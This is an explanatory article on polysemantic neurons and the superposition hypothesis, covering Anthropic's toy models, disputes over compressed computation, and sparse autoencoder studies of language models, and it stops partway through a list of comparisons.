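# Polysemantic neurons and superposition: Anthropic's argument and its rivals

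## What are polysemantic neurons, and how does the superposition argument explain them?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it, and it "responds to" an input when that input makes the activation large. Some neurons, called monosemantic, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, while polysemantic neurons respond to several things with no apparent connection. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have proposed that polysemantic neurons arise because a network represents more properties of its inputs than it has neurons, and stores them in overlapping patterns of activity. They call this superposition.

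### What the neurons look like

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether the neuron detects some visual detail that cats and cars share, the researchers adjusted the pixels of images step by step to make them activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images had whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no common element that would explain all three.

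Language models also have polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show a neuron in GPT2-Medium, a larger model, that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

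These neurons are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its output by studying its parts. The simplest plan would be to label every neuron and then read the connections between them. A strong positive connection from a "wheel" neuron to a "car" neuron is easy to interpret, but a strong connection from the cat-and-car neuron could relate to cats or to cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider separately. The activations are ambiguous as well. When the neuron in the small language model fires, a researcher who sees only that neuron can't tell whether it is responding to Korean or to a footnote.

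### Where the idea came from

Black and colleagues found that Geoffrey Hinton had discussed neurons with several meanings as early as 1981. Neuroscientists have a related notion, "mixed selectivity". According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), Rigotti and colleagues coined the term for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode a combination of internal and external variables during a complex task. The parallel with artificial networks is loose, since the variables such a cell combines may well belong together in the task.

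The earliest case that Black and colleagues could find in machine learning comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. They sorted the images that most activate a neuron into clusters and synthesised a picture for each cluster. Many neurons were "multifaceted" in the sense that they responded to different views of one concept. The output neuron for "grocery store", for example, responds both to rows of produce and to a shop front seen from the car park. But some neurons in the middle of the network seemed to be "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts". An image synthesised for one of them looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver.

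That neuron may not be polysemantic at all. The fifteen images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best. They tried two other visualisation methods to find out whether it really combined unrelated features, but the results were inconclusive. Calling a neuron polysemantic depends on a person judging that its inputs are unrelated, and that person can miss a connection the network has learned. The cat-and-car neuron is a firmer case only because someone looked for a shared feature and found none.

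*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had published that neuron more than two years before *Zoom In*, as an example of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". It concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. *Zoom In* named the phenomenon and suggested a cause. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, and apparently nothing else, by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer had no such neuron. Instead, the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so it had mixed the two features after separating them. Olah and colleagues guessed that this saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The example is suggestive, but it is one circuit in one network, and it doesn't show that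 the later layer had run out of neurons.

### The terms of the argument

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) presented the full argument two years later and set out the vocabulary that most later work has adopted.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is Korean". Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory definition and consider three. The first, any function of the input, would count an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" as much as "cat". The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has discovered and chemists have not. The third, which they had in mind while writing, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They call this "slightly circular". Under this definition, a network with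 one neuron per feature is the natural state, and a network with polysemantic neurons is a compressed version of it.

A *feature direction* is the pattern of activations that stands for a feature. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a list of m numbers, which one can treat as a vector in m-dimensional space. Suppose that Korean text raises the first neuron by 0.8 and the second by 0.6 and leaves the others alone. The direction for "Korean" is then (0.8, 0.6, 0, …, 0). A single neuron is a direction too, one with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere. (Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for the directions themselves, so the word shifts a little from paper to paper.)

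The *linear representation hypothesis* is that networks represent features as directions, and that when several features are present their directions add up. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction.

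A layer has a *privileged basis* when something in its design makes the individual neurons special directions. Usually this is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron means, and polysemantic neurons need an explanation. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, because one could apply an invertible linear map to all of them, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically although every coordinate has changed. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate of an embedding means.

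A feature is *sparse* if it is absent from most inputs. Few words in a large collection of text refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature that represents him has a tiny probability p of being active at a given word.

*Interference* is the error that arises when directions overlap. Suppose the directions for "Korean" and "citation" each have length 1, and their inner product is 0.1. Given a Korean text with no citation, a later neuron that measures activity along the "citation" direction will measure 0.1. It would measure zero if the two directions were at right angles.

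### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument for superposition goes as follows.

1. Networks represent features as directions in the space of a layer's activations.
2. There are more features that would be useful to the network than the layer has neurons.
3. Most of these features are sparse.
4. When features are sparse, a network with a nonlinear function gains more from representing extra features than it loses to interference.
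5. Therefore the network represents more features than the layer has neurons, in directions that overlap. This is superposition.

Elhage and colleagues support the claim about directions partly with findings such as the word-embedding arithmetic and partly by pointing out that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature has a direction. Others doubt that the claim holds for every feature. Black and colleagues multiplied all the activations in one layer of an image classifier by a constant, which leaves their direction unchanged, yet the network's answer changed from cougar to cheetah. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which linear features are the best representation of every concept, from a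 weak one that covers only some concepts. It reports good support for the weak version and several counterexamples to the strong one. The superposition argument probably still works if only the weak version is true, provided that the features with directions outnumber the neurons.

The second premise rests on plausibility more than on measurement. Nobody has a list of the features that a language model could use, but if every famous person, programming language and type of clause counts as a feature, 512 neurons are too few to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues assume that features vary in importance, so a floppy-ear detector helps a great deal in a classifier that must tell dog breeds apart, while other features would hardly reduce the error. Sparsity has somewhat better support. Most positions in a photograph contain neither a curve nor a dog's head, and researchers studying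 the statistics of natural images made the same point in the 1990s.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which draws on a fact of geometry. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at exact right angles to each other, but if we allow a small overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. These overlaps create false signals, such as the "citation" reading of 0.1 on a Korean text in the example above. The later neuron can remove that signal by subtracting 0.1 from whatever it reads and applying ReLU, while a real citation still comes through at 0.9. A purely linear network cannot do this.

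The filter fails when several overlapping features are active together. Two false signals of 0.1 add up to 0.2, and half of that gets past the threshold. Sparsity makes this less common. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two given features coincide on only one input in ten thousand, so each feature is active a hundred times as often as that pair coincides. But with 10,000 such features, about a hundred would be active on a typical input, and many small overlaps could swamp the signal. A related result in mathematics, compressed sensing, gives some reassurance because it shows that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if most of the numbers in the long list are zero.

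Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if training finds the better arrangement. Elhage and colleagues built their toy models largely to test whether it does.

### From superposition to neurons, and back again

Elhage and colleagues write that "polysemanticity is inevitable" if a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, if a layer of 512 neurons represents 513 features, each feature must change the activation of at least one neuron, or it would leave no trace in the layer. If we match each feature to one neuron that it changes, at least two features must share a neuron, because there are more features than neurons. That neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic.

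This step is deductive, and it doesn't depend on sparsity or even on features being directions. But with 513 features, it guarantees only one shared neuron among the 512. With eight times as many features as neurons, the average neuron must respond to at least eight features, but the sharing could still be very uneven. The argument also counts any change in activation as a response, however slight, whereas researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by looking at the inputs that activate them most. And it doesn't guarantee that the features sharing a neuron are unrelated. Explaining neurons like the one for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean requires knowing how a network arranges its directions as well as how many it has.

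Superposition would explain the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, but so might something else. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. Cats activate the first neuron strongly and the second weakly, and cars do the reverse. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though there are no more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore evidence for superposition only to the extent that researchers can rule out rival explanations or show that those would produce something different from what they see.

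Anthropic's papers mostly present superposition as one possible cause of polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues write that "One explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis", and Bricken and colleagues that "One potential cause of polysemanticity is superposition". Bricken and colleagues also describe a case of their own in which neurons become polysemantic without superposition. But in the introduction to the web version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues write that their theory "explains why neurons are sometimes" monosemantic and sometimes polysemantic, without mentioning other causes. Two months later, Black and colleagues wrote only that superposition may cause some of the polysemantic neurons seen in practice. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still called superposition a hypothesis for large language models, arguing that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it.

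## How do the toy models show that networks store more features than they have neurons?

The features of a real network are unknown, so nobody can count them and compare the total with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues instead generated artificial data in which every feature is known, trained very small networks to pass those features through a narrow layer, and checked how many could still be recovered afterward.

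### The basic model

The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers, then uses the same matrix, transposed, to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i, and each entry of WᵀW is the inner product of two directions. If the directions are all at right angles and have length 1, WᵀW has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Any non-zero entry off the diagonal is interference. When a constant in b is negative, adding it before the ReLU removes small false signals, as subtracting 0.1 did in the "citation" example.

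Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average over inputs of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. This gives the network a reason to keep some features rather than others.

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 percent less important than the one before. A linear version of the model, without the ReLU, always kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important ones each kept their own. At high sparsity, all the features the model represented shared dimensions. A larger model with 80 features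 and 20 dimensions behaved similarly, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest possible case shows why it helps for features to share a dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through it with two features and one dimension to store them in. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). With W = [1, −1], the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and rebuilds the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

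| Input (x₁, x₂) | Stored number h | Output | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | p² |

Only the last input fails. The two features cancel, the stored number is the same as for an empty input, and the network misses both. The expected error is therefore 2p². The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always output zero for the second, which costs 1 whenever the second feature is on, or p on average. At p = 0.05 sharing costs 0.005 and dropping a feature costs 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing wins whenever p is below one half. (A network that drops a feature can do slightly better by always guessing its average value, p. That brings 0.05 down to 0.0475 and the break-even point down to one third.)

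This works only because of the ReLU. On the input (1, 0), a linear network with the same weights outputs (1, −1), so whenever one feature is on, the output for the other is wrong by the same amount. The total error is 2p, twice the error from dropping a feature. Scaling the readout helps a little, but Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are. That leaves exactly as much error as reproducing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other, so a linear network gains nothing by sharing.

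Elhage and colleagues make the same point for any number of features. They split the loss according to how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, inputs with a single active feature dominate. For these inputs, one part of the loss falls as the network represents more features, and another rises with interference. In a linear network, positive and negative interference increase the loss equally. A ReLU sets negative interference on an inactive feature to zero, which is the correct output, so that interference adds nothing to the loss. That is why the first features to share a dimension point in opposite directions.

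### Sudden changes and regular shapes

The switch from dropping a feature to sharing a dimension is abrupt. Suppose, in the on/off example, that the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, with I no greater than 1. The expected loss is (1 + I)p² from sharing and Ip from dropping the second feature, so sharing is better when p is below I/(1 + I). For I = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.09. As p falls below the threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing. They trained networks of this size, ten for each setting, while varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. The results fell into three regions, in which the network ignored the second feature, shared the dimension, or gave the second feature the whole dimension.

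Some boundaries in the diagram are less sharp than others. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out b, and found that in part of the diagram the best weights change smoothly from one solution to another. He also found a fourth outcome when features are dense and both matter. The two weights are then nearly equal, so the network stores something like the sum of the features and can't represent them separately.

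With more dimensions, the directions form regular shapes. Three features fit into a plane at 120° to each other, so each pair has an inner product of −½. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If all three are equally active, they cancel, as the pair did. Five features form a pentagon, where neighbouring directions have positive inner products, so the network needs a negative b to remove the false signals.

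To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its *dimensionality* as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. A feature in an opposite pair has ½, in a triangle ⅔ and in a pentagon ⅖. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at fractions like these instead of spreading out evenly. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the pattern is at least partly peculiar to their model, and it does look that way, since a slightly different model gives different shapes.

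The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, but the number of features a network can store does not, because the network has to recover combinations of features as well as single ones. Elhage and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing to derive that m must be at least of the order of n·p·log(1/p) for accurate recovery. For a given sparsity, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although the ratio of features to dimensions gets large as p gets small.

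### When sharing pays

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, uses the slightly different model, which divides a layer's dimensions among features. The paper calls each feature's share its capacity, which is the same quantity as Dᵢ, and proves that the shares can't add up to more than m. At the optimum, a little more capacity must lower the loss equally for every feature with a fractional share, since otherwise the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. If each increase in capacity lowers the loss less than the last, features of middling importance end up sharing dimensions. If each increase lowers it more than the last, the loss is lowest when some features get a full dimension and the rest get nothing.

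To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring, which makes the problem solvable by hand. The task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σvᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures interference. The number k is the kurtosis of the features, which is 3 for a normal distribution and high when most of their variation comes from rare, large values. The larger k is, the less interference matters relative to the first sum. Scherlis and colleagues show that sharing is optimal only when k is above 3.

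Sparse features pass this test easily. A feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 once p is below 0.6 and reaches 36 at p = 0.05. Even then, the most important features get a full dimension and the least important get none, as in the ReLU model. The exact threshold is specific to the squaring model. The geometry also differs, since the squaring model has one large, fairly disordered group of features and the ReLU model has small polygons. But in both models sparsity makes it worthwhile for features to share dimensions, which is the result the superposition argument depends on.

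### Which features share

So far the features have been independent. In the two-feature example, only inputs where both features are on produce an error, so if these occur with probability q, the error is 2q. Features that never occur together can therefore share a dimension without error. If they always occur together, the error is 2p, and the network would do better to drop one of them.

Trained networks behave this way. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store two pairs of features in two dimensions. It placed the members of a pair in opposite directions if they were never active together, and at right angles if they always were. With three pairs whose members were always active together, there was no longer room for right angles, and the network placed the members of each pair side by side. When space was even tighter, it merged each pair and stored only the sum of the two features.

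This helps to explain why the features of a polysemantic neuron look unrelated. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom appear together, so they can share a neuron with little interference, whereas fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same pictures and would interfere more. Olah and colleagues had guessed that cars and dogs share neurons for this reason. The explanation is incomplete, because some closely related features also rarely appear together. A sentence is rarely in both Korean and Japanese, for example, so those two features should also be good candidates for sharing a neuron.

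### From directions to neurons

Strictly speaking, the basic model has no neurons in its narrow layer, because that layer, like a word embedding, has no privileged basis. To give the layer neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU there too:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

*Toy Models of Superposition* used networks with five neurons and ten features, each feature 25 percent less important than the one before. Small networks like these often get stuck in poor solutions, so the paper trained 1,000 for each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss.

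When p was 0.5 or more, each of the five neurons represented one feature. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons, and the next three shared the remaining two through a kind of binary code. Between 0.05 and 0.08, the network represented eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic. Below about 0.04, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten pairs, so the network could represent all ten features, with each neuron responding to four of them.

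Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can therefore exist in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1, and the balance between them depends on sparsity. These solutions are the best of 1,000 attempts, so the experiment mainly shows which arrangement is optimal, although Elhage and colleagues report that typical solutions were often similar.

A more serious weakness, which Elhage and colleagues point out, is that the model's task is to copy its input, and a ReLU in the middle doesn't help with copying. When they gave the hidden neurons adjustable constants, training made all the constants positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. When they removed the constants but supplied enough features, the network imitated a constant by averaging over many features. A real layer needs its nonlinear neurons to compute something, so a better test would use a task that requires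 them.

### Computing with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute absolute values. Features now range from −1 to 1, and the network must output |xᵢ| for each. Two neurons per feature are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned that solution. They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons. Forty neurons can handle only 20 features this way if no neuron is shared.

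When p was 0.3 or higher, every neuron represented one feature. At 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented the less important features, and at 0.001 all 40 were highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, and the other features would show only at lower activations. Researchers had already seen this in language models, where neurons that seem to represent one feature at their strongest activations often respond to others at weaker ones.

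Elhage and colleagues traced how one of these networks handled interference. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and send half the result to the first output and twice the result to the second. If x₁ = 1, the neuron's activation is 2. The first output gets 1, which is correct, but the second gets a false signal of 4. If x₂ = −1, the activation is ½. The second output gets its correct 1, and the first gets a false signal of only ¼. The unequal weights therefore put nearly all the interference on the second output. Another neuron strongly inhibits that output whenever x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

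Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but are much less sure about the geometry. They designed the data to have sparse features, and more of them than the layer has dimensions. The experiments show that training on such data leads features to share dimensions, but they aren't evidence that real data have these properties.

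### The dispute over compressed computation

Elhage and colleagues could not say how much the absolute-value network gained by sharing neurons, because changing the sparsity changes the task, so the losses cannot be compared. Later researchers tried to measure the gain against a fixed baseline, which led to a dispute.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. One neuron can do this perfectly for one feature, so the obvious solution is to handle 50 features and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that their solutions depended less on sparsity than superposition should, and called the phenomenon "compressed computation".

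Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network placed its 100 features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a connection that bypassed the neurons carried this input straight to the output. Since random directions overlap slightly, a little of each feature leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had to fit ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leaks, and they could lower the loss by correcting the leaks without computing any more ReLUs. The advantage vanished when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero and grew, up to a point, as they made M larger. A network trained with the leaks fell back to the baseline as soon as training continued without them.

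Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, later revived the idea in a different form. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) They removed the bypass, so that only shared neurons could give a real advantage. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error. An error of 1 then adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of 0.1, compared with 100 under squared error, so ignoring a feature is penalized much more heavily. The network now computed all 100 features about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that handles only half of them.

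Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To test this mechanism, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tried, the strongest output switched to the second feature. This is good evidence that small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but it also shows that sparse features and a shortage of neurons aren't always enough to make them do so.

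The absolute-value network did share neurons under squared error, so the choice of loss can't fully explain when networks share neurons. The final ReLU may matter too, because it removes false signals from that network's outputs, and the compressed-computation network has no ReLU there. Shi and colleagues warn against concluding from this one task that computing in superposition always needs a special loss. Language models are trained to give a high probability to the correct next word, not to minimise either kind of error, and these experiments don't show whether that training encourages or discourages computing in superposition.

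Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that a layer with suitable random weights already contains, in readable form, whether both features in any pair of its inputs are present. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that finding this information in a trained layer of a larger network doesn't show that training put it there, or that the rest of the network uses it.

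## What have sparse autoencoders shown about trained language models?

Researchers chose the features in the toy models, but in a trained language model they can record only the activations. From those they must estimate which directions represent features and how strongly each feature is present. Shi and colleagues point out that standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are neurons, so they can't find all the features of a layer in superposition. Since 2023 the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a longer list of directions, called a dictionary.

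### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

A dictionary with more directions than neurons can account for the same activations in many ways. Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), and the direction for "Korean" from the earlier example, (0.8, 0.6). If the activations are (0.8, 0.6), the cause could be "Korean" alone with strength 1, the other two features with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, or a mixture of all three. But if features are sparse, one active feature is a more likely cause than two, so "Korean" is the best guess.

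Sparsity also helps to find the directions in the first place. If "Korean" is a feature, many samples will lie along the line through (0.8, 0.6), and a dictionary that contains this direction can account for each of them with one active entry instead of two. An SAE finds such directions by trial and error. For a layer's activations h, it computes

z = ReLU(A(h − c) + a)

h′ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

and training adjusts A, a, c and the directions dⱼ to reduce the average over samples of

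L = |h − h′|² + λΣⱼzⱼ

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a constant c from the activations and computes a number zⱼ for each dictionary entry. The constants in a serve as thresholds, like b in the toy model. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions, each scaled by its zⱼ.

The squared error in the loss keeps h′ close to h. The second term, called an L1 penalty, raises the loss as the entries zⱼ grow. In the example, the penalty is 1.4λ with two entries active and λ with "Korean" alone. Without the penalty, an SAE could copy the activations perfectly with two entries per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, and we would learn nothing about features. The directions all have length 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions long and the zⱼ small.

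The penalty makes the SAE underestimate every strength a little. If a single entry should have strength s, minimising (s − z)² + λz gives z = s − λ/2. Some later designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest zⱼ instead.

More powerful algorithms for learning a dictionary exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might extract features the model could not access. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose encoder is a linear step followed by a ReLU, much like a layer of the model. They call the dictionary's entries "features", but "units" is more neutral because it leaves open whether an entry matches anything the network represents.

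### A unit for Arabic script

The 512-neuron model that Bricken and colleagues studied is a transformer, the standard design for language models. They trained it on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 units. They mostly analyzed one with 4,096 units, eight times the number of neurons. Of these units, 168 were never active in 100 million samples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

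One of the units responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the unit is active. That second share rises from 25 percent when the unit is barely active to 98 percent when it is strongly active. The unit is inactive on some Arabic text, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic unit is active there.

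To find out whether the model uses this direction, Bricken and colleagues subtracted the unit's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model. Arabic tokens became less likely where they were the correct continuation. When they held units at a high value, the model produced text that fitted their interpretation of those units. These results are stronger evidence than the activations alone, because the SAE's training did not use the model's output.

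No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way this unit does. Bricken and colleagues checked the 20 inputs that most activate each neuron and found Arabic script in only one input, for one neuron. The unit's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the unit's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. This fits the toy models' prediction that features can share neurons if they rarely occur together. An SAE trained on a second model, identical except for its random starting weights, contained a very similar unit, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two units' activations.

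### How typical is it?

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic unit partly because a computer can easily recognise Arabic characters. To assess more typical units, one of them rated 162 units and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic at its strongest activations. The median score was 12 for the units and 0 for the neurons, where anything above 8 meant "quite interpretable" and 0 meant that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented. These scores came from a single author, but an automated test gave a similar result. The language model Claude wrote a description of each unit or neuron and then used it to predict which tokens that unit or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for units and 58 percent for neurons, compared with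 50 percent for random guessing.

The researchers also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The loss rose 21 percent as much as it did when the whole layer was set to zero, so the dictionary recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 units recovered 94.5 percent. These figures don't measure the share of features found, because a rare feature hardly affects the average loss. Bricken and colleagues note that the missing 21 percent could involve a very large number of rare features.

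The units also depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 units, one responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 there are three, and with 16,384 there are many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of the three responds mainly to letters in base64 and another to digits. The third, which puzzled the researchers at first, responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a real distinction they had not thought to look for. But a larger dictionary also has more than a hundred units that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts, and it is less clear that each is a separate feature of the network.

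Bricken and colleagues suspect that an ideal set of features exists, and that a small dictionary summarises it by merging similar ones. If so, it is harmless that features split in larger dictionaries. But nobody can learn how many features the layer represents by counting a dictionary's units, because the researcher chooses how many units it has.

### What the units prove

We would expect to find interpretable units with directions spread over many neurons if the layer is in superposition, but they could also appear without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only "cat" and "car", with directions at right angles. When both are present with strength 1, a dictionary with one unit for each has a sparsity penalty of 2λ, which is λ times the sum of the units' strengths. A third unit with a direction halfway between the two could reproduce the same activations alone with a strength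 of about 1.41, reducing the penalty to about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room, adding this unit for pictures that contain both a cat and a car therefore lowers the penalty. The dictionary would then have three interpretable units for two neurons, but the layer would not be in superposition, because the third unit carries no information beyond the other two.

Something similar could explain part of the feature splitting. Shi and colleagues argue that evidence of superposition must show that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions. A large dictionary supplies only candidate features. The variety of specific units that Bricken and colleagues found makes superposition plausible in their model, but it doesn't prove that the layer represents more than 512 features.

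Another problem is identifiability, or whether the activations contain enough information to single out the right dictionary. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified SAE, without the penalty or the constants, for features arranged in opposite pairs or polygons as in the toy models. They proved that a dictionary with exactly the right directions minimises the loss, but that it is the only one to do so when features are extremely sparse. Even with the right directions, the strengths can be wrong. For example, when two features in opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. The features have partly cancelled in the layer itself, so no decoder could tell from those activations that both were present.

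### Dictionaries that start random and stay close to random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE that scores well has found the right features. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four reproduced about two thirds of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK found 43 percent and the rest found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common features.

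The test is demanding because the compressed-sensing formula from the toy models, n·p·log(1/p), gives about 100 dimensions for these numbers, and the data had no more than that. But TopK's success in the easier version shows that the directions could be found there, and the other three failed to find them even though they reproduced the activations fairly well.

The second test used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 units. Korznikov and colleagues gave each unit a random direction and allowed training to move it only slightly, so that its cosine similarity with the starting direction never fell below 0.8. They compared these restricted SAEs with ordinary ones in four ways:

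- **Reconstruction.** The restricted SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent with full training.
- **Interpretability.** A language model described each unit and then used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Accuracy was 0.88, against 0.90.
- **Probing.** The researchers looked for the single unit that best predicts a property such as the sentiment of a review. The accuracy was 0.69, against 0.72.
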